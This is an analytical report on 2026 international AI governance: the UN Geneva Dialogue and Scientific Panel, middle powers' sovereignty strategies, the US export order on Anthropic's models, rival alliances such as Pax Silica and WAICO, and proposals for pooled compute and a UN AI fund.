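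People from developing countries may have more influence in a body where they hold fewer seats but help draft the text. Nearly half of the Scientific Panel's members come from developing regions, which people at the Foundation's February meeting regarded as a good sign. This is well below the share of developing countries in the General Assembly, where the G77 alone has more than two-thirds of the seats. But the Panel's members are responsible for its report, so members such as Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria can object to a sentence before publication. Ministers at the Dialogue could not do this with its summary.

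One would expect a body with that membership to pay attention to smaller languages and to safeguards that miss local dangers, though nobody can say how the report would have read with different members. The Panel's balance could also matter less than it appears to. The participants in New York advised scientific panels to rely on a small, empowered core writing team, and if most of that team came from rich countries, the origins of the other members would make little difference. Members also serve in a personal capacity, so Marivate contributes a researcher's judgement rather than a vote on behalf of the African Group.

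Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the safety discussion, is more hopeful about both bodies. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasts the Panel with the G7 meeting in June, where heads of state and technology executives sat together while the rest of the world watched. She hopes a shared scientific basis will lead to common rules, much as governments built a single framework for aviation safety after 1944.

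Finlay is right about who was at each table, but the people at the G7 table can decide which models to release, which chips to export and what their governments will buy. The Panel cannot recommend any of this, and the Dialogue cannot require it. In aviation, small countries had something to bargain with because airlines needed their permission to land. AI companies can often reach users in a small country without comparable permission, so that country's government has less to bargain with.

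### The critique from Digital Futures Lab

Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue for its choice of co-chairs, its consultation, and its willingness to ask whether it had anything to add to existing forums. But they criticise it for not extending this openness to the economic and political causes of the problem. They argue that the Dialogue assumes more AI is desirable and that countries without it have a deficit to overcome, which leaves little room to ask who profits when AI spreads or whether it works in development projects. They see the same assumptions in the programme's order, which put opportunities and divides ahead of safety and human rights.

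The difficulty with this objection is that governments themselves had asked for capacity-building first. If the organisers had put surveillance and corporate power at the top, many delegations from developing countries might reasonably have complained that outsiders were again choosing their priorities for them. Aneja and Gupta would reply that power is also unequal within countries. A ministry that buys an AI system to detect welfare fraud does not necessarily speak for the people whose payments it stops. Both points are right, and they show why "the Global South had a voice" is too vague a claim to assess. Its governments and some of its organised civil society had a voice, but it is much more doubtful that the people who live with these systems did.

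Aneja and Gupta also complain that the Dialogue and the Panel described harms without making clear who was responsible, whether AI companies or governments that promote and misuse the technology. They found war and domestic surveillance largely missing. The Assembly had ruled military AI out of scope, so the organisers could do little about the omission of war, but surveillance would have fitted easily into the discussion on human rights.

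They describe the United States as absent from Geneva, but an American representative spoke there, so their other description, "peripheral", is more accurate. Their underlying point is still serious, because a government that can pursue its aims through its own companies and export rules has little reason to invest in a forum where its seat counts for no more than Lesotho's. The Center on International Cooperation identifies a related problem with universal membership, which makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it harder for participants to agree on anything of substance.

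Regional processes look like the most practical of the changes Aneja and Gupta propose. They want these to meet regularly, with the authority and money to influence the Dialogue's priorities, instead of feeding one-off consultations into a central event. Officials and community groups could then take part earlier and closer to home. The processes would need funding, which may be hard to find, judging by the list of travel donors.

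They also want obligations, including compulsory disclosure by AI companies and enforceable red lines. States would have to give the Dialogue a new mandate for that or negotiate a separate agreement, and the countries with the most compute would have the most reason to resist. The practical tools they suggest are easier to adopt. Without waiting for a treaty, a health ministry could use a standard contract clause that requires a supplier to disclose test results and report serious failures. A large company might refuse such a clause from Malawi alone, but would find that harder if twenty countries used the same one.

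## Middle powers between American and Chinese AI

Taking part in the Geneva Dialogue gave governments little influence over the companies and countries that supply AI, so many are looking for leverage elsewhere. Some are building data centres at home, others are moving closer to Washington or Beijing, and at least one is doing both. Ministers often called their goal "AI sovereignty", but they meant different things by it, and some of their plans would leave their countries almost as dependent as before.

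### Owning, controlling and switching

A country depends on a supplier if losing it would do serious harm and the country could not replace it in time. A country can therefore use foreign AI without depending on it. A city council that drafts its newsletter with an American chatbot could manage if it lost access tomorrow, but a tax office that has rebuilt its fraud checks around the same chatbot could not.

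A minister who seeks AI sovereignty may want the country to own an AI system, control it, or be able to switch to another. A country owns a system if the state or a domestic company has legal title to the chips, the data centre or the model. It controls a system if it decides who uses it, where its data goes, how it behaves and whether it stays on. It is able to switch if it can replace a supplier before the loss of that supplier does much damage.

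A country can own its AI infrastructure, control its models, or be able to withstand the loss of a supplier without having the other two advantages. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on a rented server controls the model but doesn't own the machine. If it instead buys AI services from two foreign companies, it owns nothing and controls little, but it could lose either company without much disruption.

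Switching is also the easiest of the three to quantify. Suppose a tax office loses $1 million for every day its AI system is down. If a replacement takes 90 days, the office would lose $90 million. If staff have already tested a second system and can start it in three days, the loss falls to $3 million, even though the office owns no more than before.

Lebanon's minister for technology and AI came close to this idea in Geneva, describing sovereignty as "capability and choice" rather than isolation. Cameron Kerry, acting US commerce secretary in 2013, takes a similar view. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), he recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country seeks sovereignty only where it is useful and feasible.

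### What governments announced in Geneva

Saudi Arabia presented the largest plan. According to the United Nations transcript of the opening plenary, its minister said the kingdom would reach 6 gigawatts of capacity in the coming years, while the world would need more than 80. The Saudi share would then be at most 7.5%. At the efficiency of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, 6 gigawatts could run about 3.5 to 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what China had then. But Saudi Arabia would have to import practically all of the chips, so it would still depend on American export licences even if it owned them.

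The United Arab Emirates is building AI infrastructure abroad as well as at home. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the country invests in Africa and South America because decentralisation helps to prevent tyranny. Such investment spreads data centres more widely, which could give an African host country faster connections and some power to regulate the site. But it doesn't spread ownership as widely, because the host would depend on an Emirati investor and on whoever licenses the chips.

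Kazakhstan's Data Center Valley project aims for at least 1 gigawatt. The country launched two supercomputer clusters last year, which its minister called the largest in the region, and it expects to complete a fibre-optic route across the Caspian Sea in 2026. It seems to want other countries' data and computing work to pass through it, which would bring in revenue and give larger neighbours a reason to stay on good terms.

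The EU used the most ambitious language. In its written statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it promised a "sovereign AI ecosystem" based on a new Cloud and AI Development Act and AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for developing AI. Portugal and Spain have a joint project to host one, which Portugal's minister said would make the Iberian Peninsula a hub for "digital sovereignty". Europe has a stronger claim than most to some control over the supply chain, since ASML's machines are Dutch, but the gigafactories will probably still run mainly on American-designed chips.

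Portugal has also released Amália, an open language model for Portuguese culture. Portugal's minister argued that language is a form of sovereignty too, and noted that almost 300 million people speak Portuguese. Most of them live in Brazil, so a model made for Portugal may suit only a small share of them. Still, Amália is likely to cost far less than a gigafactory, and it addresses a need for AI suited to Portuguese language and culture that more chips would not meet.

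Thailand offered a place to test AI rules in practice, rather than gigawatts of computing capacity. Its digital economy minister, Chaichanok Chidchob, said the country had strong partnerships with all the major AI ecosystems and invited UN members to use it as a "sandbox", according to the United Nations transcript of the second day's plenary. He did not explain what they would test or who would pay. But being on good terms with every supplier would make it much easier for Thailand to switch between them.

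Bahrain, by contrast, presented its heavy use of foreign technology as an achievement. Its minister said the government had moved about 85% of its computing workloads to the cloud, and that he was proud to host Amazon's first cloud region in the Middle East. For a small state, a well-run foreign cloud may be more reliable than anything it could build itself, as long as the supplier continues to provide the service.

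### Eighteen days in June

The United States had tested that condition a few weeks earlier. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic to place export controls on its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered every location outside the United States, as well as foreign governments, companies and individuals. In response, Anthropic cut off access to both models for all its customers, including Americans.

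*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that on 26 June Anthropic said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and the next day Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide. The EU had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days.

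The government had serious reason to worry, because Mythos is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which makes it useful to attackers. But the same ability helps defenders, and the order shut out those in allied countries along with everyone else.

Until then, American export controls had mainly targeted chips and other hardware, according to the German broadcaster DW. Chip controls stop a country from adding computing capacity but leave its existing machines running. A control on a proprietary model can cut off a service people already use, which took about a day in June.

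The order probably did limited practical damage, because it covered only two new models and lasted less than three weeks. It seems to have done more damage to trust. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the government's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use" in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff another wake-up call for Europe. Kerry reports that about 46 countries were already putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects, so the order strengthened an existing trend.

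### Proprietary American or open-weight Chinese

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, each of which exposes a country to different problems.

| Risk | Proprietary American model, used over the internet | Open-weight Chinese model, run on hardware the country controls |
|---|---|---|
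| Withdrawal | The company or the US government can end access within a day | Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but the developer can stop releasing new ones |
| Price | The company sets it and can raise it | The weights are usually free, but the country pays for chips, electricity and staff |
| Data access | Questions and documents pass through the company's systems | Data can stay in the country |
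| Embedded values | The company decides how the model behaves, and customers can change only part of it | Training may reflect Chinese content rules, though users can retrain the model |
| Security | The developer can watch for misuse and fix faults for every customer | The country must find and fix faults itself, and anyone can remove the safeguards |

The advantages in the right-hand column apply only if the country runs the model itself. People who use a Chinese company's app send their data to that company and can lose access, much as with an American company's app.

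A European ministry that keeps sensitive records away from American AI services is responding to a kind of data access that has happened before. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks described how American intelligence collected foreigners' internet traffic from US companies. Kerry, who was in government at the time, recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

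Neither superpower is neutral on values. Chinese developers work under state censorship, which can affect what a model will say about subjects such as Taiwan. The American government openly wants other countries to adopt US technologies, standards and governance models, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Open-weight models have an advantage here because a university can test them for slanted answers and retrain them, though it can correct only the slanted answers it notices.

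The best case for the American systems is security. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, wrote after the June order that many Chinese AI systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5. It also expected them to match Fable 5's capabilities within months, and pointed out that US export controls cannot restrict them. A ministry without its own engineers may be safer with a supplier that monitors misuse, while one with a good technical team and confidential data has more reason to run an open model.

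Few countries have to choose either American or Chinese AI for every use. Companies already mix American and Chinese models, according to participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise. France's Mistral models and the UAE's Falcon models are also options, though they are less capable.

### How many chips a free model needs

The minimum number of accelerators needed to run an open-weight model depends on the model's size. Accelerators hold the weights in their fast memory, and the memory required is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes per parameter.

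Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about one trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights requires at least 13 H100s. Storing each parameter more precisely takes more memory, while rounding it saves memory but may reduce quality.

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | H100s needed | Servers of eight H100s |
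|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |

These figures are minimums, since the model also needs memory to keep track of each conversation. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each piece of text it produces. This greatly reduces computation but not memory, because the next piece may need different parameters, so the model has to keep all of them in memory. Newer models may be larger or smaller, but their minimum memory can be calculated the same way.

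Almost any government can obtain one or two servers and use them to keep a capable model running, whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Serving a whole population is much harder. Kenya's minister said in Geneva that the country's online government services platform has 13 million users. If 1% of them used an AI assistant at the same moment, and one eight-chip server could handle 200 conversations at once, Kenya would need 650 servers, or 5,200 accelerators. Both assumptions are illustrative, but even a fifth of those accelerators would exceed the number of GPUs that, according to reported remarks by the UN's technology envoy, are available to African researchers and developers working on local-language models.

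Most of those accelerators would probably be Nvidia's, so a government that adopts a Chinese model to avoid depending on the United States may still need American permission to run it on a large scale.

Smaller models need much less memory. An eight-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, at two bytes per parameter, needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one good gaming graphics card. It is far less capable than Kimi K2, but it may be enough to sort letters from the public or translate a form. A ministry could then reserve its scarce accelerators for work that needs a larger model.

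Open weights therefore reduce dependence without ending it. If the United States blocked all further chip sales, a Kenyan service running an open-weight model on the country's own servers would continue until the machines wore out, probably for several years. The government would have that time to find another supplier, compared with perhaps a day if the service relied on a proprietary model and lost access to it.

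### What the superpowers offer

Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation. Many other countries sent ministers.

In her speech, Strickland argued that industry, unlike government, knows the state and direction of AI development, so voluntary cooperation between the two is the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up. She presented the spread of American AI as an opportunity for bilateral diplomacy and "peaceful competition", and she did not attack the UN.

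Most of the stated objections to UN-led governance come from Michael Kratsios, who directs her office. At the Security Council in September 2025, he rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published two months earlier, says that many international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China's influence in them is growing. As an alternative, Kratsios proposed that partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure.

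This case is partly reasonable, because a treaty among 193 countries would take years to negotiate and AI models now change within months. But the Dialogue cannot regulate anything, so the objection applies to what it might become. Bahrain told the plenary that it was leading early work towards a study of a global AI treaty, which is much closer to what Washington fears.

American officials also disagree about whether sovereignty is desirable. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to the Asia Society. He and Kratsios can both be right only if they mean different things by sovereignty. Kratsios's offer would let a country own and run its AI on American technology, but would do little to help it switch away from that technology.

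China's industry minister told the Geneva plenary that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing it. He called open-source AI a shared asset for humanity and credited DeepSeek and Qwen with making AI much cheaper to adopt. He also promised to help developing countries build capacity through the Group of Friends.

CSIS sees this as strategic, because a UN-based system would blunt American leadership and China gains goodwill while the United States withdraws. At the Security Council, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", clearly a reference to American export controls. The motive doesn't make the free models less useful to a university in Nairobi now, but a country that gives technology away for strategic reasons may stop when its strategy changes.

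Participants in the July meeting said that open model releases by Chinese companies had done more for other countries' capacity than China's diplomatic commitments had. They had also noticed Chinese developers becoming less consistently open under commercial pressure, with some releasing models in stages.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

Each superpower has also started its own group. Pax Silica is an American-led partnership to secure the supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. The first members included Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom, and Qatar joined in January (MeriTalk counted it as the eighth member). The group's stated purpose is to reduce "coercive dependencies", which the Asia Society takes as a reference to China.

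At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, ten more members joined: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That brought the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. El Salvador joined less than two weeks before it co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. Estonia, the other co-chair, has an indirect link through the EU. These links show how quickly countries in a UN process were also making other arrangements, but they are not evidence that either co-chair was biased.

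The benefits to members are modest so far. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists a manufacturing school with Stanford University, a planned economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and PaxPass, a $50 million platform to speed up shipments of AI-related goods. That $50 million is less than the world's capital spending on AI in half an hour. PaxPass will begin as a pilot in Panama's ports.

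None of these projects guarantees a member access to American chips or models. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members want such a guarantee after the June order. Several participants in their meeting questioned what the initiative offers without a public roadmap. Helberg told the Indian news agency IANS that Pax Silica is deliberately flexible and a "two-way street" (interview in Prokerala, *AI security*, 2026). That flexibility makes it easy to join, but it leaves members with few commitments they can hold the United States to.

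The group has continued to grow closer. In November, India, the United States and eight other countries signed another declaration that treats protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

China's group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue opened. They include China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The report describes the organisation's aims in general terms, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

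Guterres attended the signing. In a speech the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi presented it as a response to the Global South's call. But participants in the July meeting noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and they saw the organisation more as an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica because its members signed a treaty, but it isn't clear that an Indonesian ministry will get any compute or training it couldn't have got otherwise.

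Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within three weeks. Its deputy prime minister signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026), and spoke in Geneva on 6 July. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then gave a speech in Shanghai praising China's leadership. Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants and a location that matters to China, so both have a reason to tolerate its membership in the other's group. A country such as Malawi has less to offer and may find it harder to get good terms from either.

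### Export controls on both sides

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

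Under the exemption, countries that rely on Chinese open models can keep running those they have already downloaded, such as Kimi K2. Access to future models is less certain, because their release would still require a licence under the simplified process, and officials could presumably refuse it. The draft could also affect a government that wants a Chinese company to install a restricted proprietary model in its national data centre. Until a final list takes effect, exporters already have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

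Washington has not offered middle powers a more predictable arrangement. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Light regulation may help American companies release better models sooner. But the June order needed neither a new law nor an international agreement, and a president who opposes robust regulation can still issue another such order. Foreign customers would be better protected by published rules on when the government may cut off access, how much notice it must give and which essential services it would spare.

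A middle power can't write those rules for Washington or Beijing, but it can keep its own copy of a good open-weight model, buy enough accelerators to run its most important public services, and practise switching to that backup once a year. This would cost far less than a gigawatt data centre and would probably be more useful if something like June happened again.

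## Sharing computing power and paying for it

Running a backup model takes accelerators, electricity and engineers, and many of the poorest countries cannot pay for all of them alone. At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Other proposals are to borrow or rent the computing power, or to spend the money on people and data instead.

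### Borrowing, renting, building and training

Each way of helping a researcher in Dakar who lacks computing power puts different people in charge. The researcher might get time on a foreign supercomputer, free credits from a cloud company, or a share of a centre that several West African governments build together. A donor might also decide that the researcher mainly needs trained colleagues and usable data.

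| Remedy | Who runs it | Who decides on access | What remains when the funding ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on existing machines | The university, agency or consortium that owns them | Usually a committee that judges research proposals | Research results and experience |
| Cloud credits | A cloud company | The company, or a funder that hands out the credits | Whatever users built, if they can afford to keep it running |
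| A shared regional centre | A body set up by the member governments, or an operator they hire | A board that divides the time among members | The machines, until they wear out |
| Skills and data | Ministries, universities and local organisations | The funder picks the projects, and whoever holds the data decides who may use it | Trained people and data sets |

Sharing time on existing machines is the quickest option to arrange, because someone has already paid for the hardware. Europe does this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes as a public-private consortium that pools supercomputing resources. Shared time suits a research project that lasts a few months, but not a health ministry's chatbot, which has to answer questions at any hour for years.

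Cloud credits are prepaid allowances for using a company's data centres. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the UN General Assembly, Guterres suggested matching companies that offer such help with countries that can use it. The companies would charge cost price, or at least below the market rate, in exchange for access to "emerging markets and talent pools". The credits would therefore be partly a gift and partly a way to win customers. A ministry that builds a service on them may later have to pay full price or rebuild the service elsewhere, so it should find out what moving would cost before it starts.

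A regional centre gives small countries a machine that none of them could justify buying alone. But only one country can host it, and the others depend on that country's power grid, courts and customs officers as well as on the chip supplier. They would need to agree in advance how to divide the computing time and what happens if the host has a dispute with one of them.

Skills and data last longer than chips, but it is harder to tell whether spending on them was effective. Guterres's financing report cites a German training programme for officials in which over 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". One official can hardly implement a national strategy, and governments that send people on such a course are probably planning a strategy already. The figure shows that the course reached the right people, but not that it changed what their governments did.

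### Three compute coalitions

Chatham House recommends compute coalitions, in which interested countries pool computing resources, infrastructure and expertise to reduce their dependence on the AI superpowers. It gives three examples, from the EU, Brazil and Africa, but only the European one clearly fits that description.

The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, combines "AI factories", built around EuroHPC's supercomputers, with up to five gigafactories of about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission wanted to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for the gigafactories. It had selected 19 AI factories by October 2025. The gigafactories were further behind, since in July 2026 Portugal was still presenting its joint project with Spain to host one.

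This plan does pool computing power, since the EU and its member states share the costs and a company in one country can apply to use a machine in another. But the members are mostly rich, and the plan is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on others, not the dependence of countries like Malawi.

Brazil's government announced its national Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) in July 2024 with a budget of 23 billion reais, then about $4 billion, through 2028. It intended more than half of the money for innovation in Brazilian companies. Chatham House includes the plan because it supports 100 collaborative research projects with Latin American and African partners. However, a joint project can share people and ideas without giving a university in Mozambique any time on a Brazilian computer. The projects' size is also unclear from their number alone.

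Chatham House's African example, an AI factory initiative, is commercial and matches a project by Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. In 2025, Cassava announced plans to install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa and to reach about 12,000 across five African countries within three to four years, at a cost of up to $720 million. According to Chatham House, the initiative develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies. This helps a Nigerian start-up that earns naira, because its computing bill no longer rises whenever the naira falls against the dollar.

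Cassava would bring far more accelerators to Africa than any UN programme has so far, but the governments are not pooling any resources. Lesotho could rent time on machines in neighbouring South Africa, at a price Cassava set and for as long as Cassava wanted its business. A compute coalition, as Chatham House uses the term, would give Lesotho a guaranteed share of the computing power and a vote on how to divide the rest.

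*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, makes a more ambitious case for pooling. It argues that "AI bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China with significant AI resources, could develop competitive frontier models together. It finds that their existing, planned and achievable computing capacity would probably be enough for the next few years, but keeping up after that would probably take much more investment. It also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China.

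That figure overstates the talent available because it counts people such as a French researcher who has worked in California for 20 years. Even if the bridge powers could bring such people home, their project would serve different needs from those of a country without a reliable power grid. A joint European model might give Senegal another supplier, but Senegal would still need staff to test the model.

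### The Global Fund for AI

The UN's main proposal is a Global Fund for AI. A UN advisory body recommended one in 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide". In the Global Digital Compact, member states asked Guterres to set out voluntary ways to pay for building AI capacity. He set them out in the July 2025 financing report, which envisages an initial $1 billion to $3 billion for the fund. In New Delhi in February 2026, he called for $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

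The financing report sorts countries into five tiers. Those at tier 0 have weak infrastructure, hardly any structured data and usually no national AI strategy. At tier 1, universities or government bodies have basic computing equipment, and the country is trying out AI in areas such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries develop their own large models. The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years, and help some of them approach tier 2.

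To reach tier 1, a country needs a minimum of computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. It also needs a national strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. The fund would therefore spend only part of its money on hardware. For the lowest tiers, Guterres recommended a small amount of local computing equipment supplemented by cloud services.

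A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other parties, including representatives of the recipients, would run the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and smaller donors and civil society could give their views through a separate advisory group. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and it would close once it had met its goals. This design would give recipients some say, but donors would probably have more, since a voluntary fund depends on their willingness to contribute.

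Guterres also considered paying recipients by results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. The fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Payment by results works best when the result is easy to measure and matters in itself, such as the number of patients on treatment. In AI, the easiest results to count are published strategies and course certificates, and a country could produce both without being able to test an AI system.

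The financing report suggests several new sources of money, including donations from large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Meeting the AI fund's $3 billion target this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate. Guterres compared the donations with an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. That is less than the AI fund's target, and governments impose the ticket charge on passengers, whereas the platforms could stop donating at any time.

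Creditor countries could also cancel some of a poor country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI. This would help a government that already planned to spend that money on AI, but one that would rather hire nurses would have to buy technology instead to get the debt relief.

The fund still appears to be only a proposal. Guterres told the Geneva Dialogue on 6 July that he would "shortly" submit his recommendations to the General Assembly, and on 17 July he promised them "soon", according to Global Issues' *Guterres*, a UN News report from Shanghai. After the Bridgetown summit, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported only that he "has proposed" the fund. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), from a fact-checking site, quotes him still calling it "proposed" that day. It is unclear whether he has formally submitted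 the recommendations, and there is no clear sign of pledges. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will probably have to raise the money.

According to the United Nations, Guterres said in New Delhi that $3 billion was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of the few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. The comparison is also no reason for such a company, or the government that taxes it, to choose to pay.

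Other funds may compete for the same donors. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026 and met in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). It will start with five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). In November, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a separate $10 billion African fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

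A summit in Kigali in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion African AI fund, 20 times the UN's target. A few months later, Guterres warned that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. He also calculated that even if the Kigali fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing. Countries outside Africa, such as Nepal and Haiti, cannot apply to an African fund, which is the best argument for a global one.

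### The network of centres

Guterres told the Dialogue that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for his other instrument, the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, according to the United Nations transcript. The network is supposed to share knowledge, promote cooperation and widen access to training. In the 2025 financing report, he also expected it to channel in-kind donations from universities, companies and governments.

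The network is cheap to start because the centres generally have their own staff and budgets. For the same reason, it adds little computing power by itself. A centre in Niger gains from a link to one in Germany only if the German centre offers it something, such as machine time or a place for a visiting engineer. The number of nominated centres doesn't show whether this happens, so a better measure would be the hours of computing time members give to researchers from other countries.

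### A Gavi for AI

In June 2025, at the UN internet governance meeting covered by Digital Watch, Fabro Steibel proposed a "GAVI for AI". Gavi is an alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. Steibel said it buys more than a third of the vaccines purchased worldwide each year. In his version for AI, one group would manage the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it. He thought countries needed access to computing capacity but did not all need their own.

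Alisson O'Beirne of the Canadian government told the meeting that countries have more negotiating power together than individually. Twenty small countries that negotiate a single contract with a cloud company can expect a lower price and better terms than Lesotho would get alone. They could also share the cost of the lawyers and engineers who check the contract.

The comparison with Gavi fits the chip market less well. Gavi has influence because it is a very large customer. A $3 billion AI fund would be a tiny customer for Nvidia, which can already sell its chips to companies that spend far more. A vaccine maker can often sell extra doses cheaply to poor countries without losing sales in rich ones, but during a chip shortage, every accelerator sold at a discount could have been sold at full price.

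Vaccines also differ from compute in that a child needs a fixed number of doses and may then be protected for decades. A country's demand for compute has no such limit, and its chips will be out of date in a few years.

This matters for AI development bonds, another idea in the financing report. Gavi's donors make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that Gavi gets the money immediately. The method nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. Guterres thought similar bonds would particularly suit data centres. They could suit the building and its power line, which may last for decades, but donors who bought chips this way might still be paying ten years after the chips were scrapped.

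Speakers disagreed about whether poor countries need computing hardware within their borders. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI pointed to services that reach people with poor connections through WhatsApp. Elena Estavillo Flores argued that people in the Global South already find ingenious solutions with few resources and could do more with better infrastructure. A WhatsApp service is better for a farmer with a question about a crop disease, but a university that wants to retrain a model needs direct access to accelerators, though it can rent them.

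Funding for the idea has been modest. O'Beirne announced $10 million from Canada's International Development Research Centre, in collaboration with Britain's foreign ministry, for an "equal compute network".

### What three billion dollars would buy

AI chips have no single market price, because large customers negotiate their own prices and newer, more powerful chips cost more. Cassava's plan gives a rough guide for Africa. It puts 12,000 GPUs at $720 million, or $60,000 each, presumably including servers, networking and other site costs. At that price, $3 billion would buy 50,000 GPUs, $1 billion would buy about 17,000, and the $10 million network would get fewer than 170.

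If each accelerator is about as powerful as an H100, the fund's 50,000 compare with other holdings as follows.

| Compared with | Size | The fund's 50,000 would be |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 | 17 to 20 million H100-equivalents | About 0.3% |
| Google's compute | About 5 million H100-equivalents | 1% |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | About 600,000 H100-equivalents | About 8% |
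| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 advanced chips | About half |
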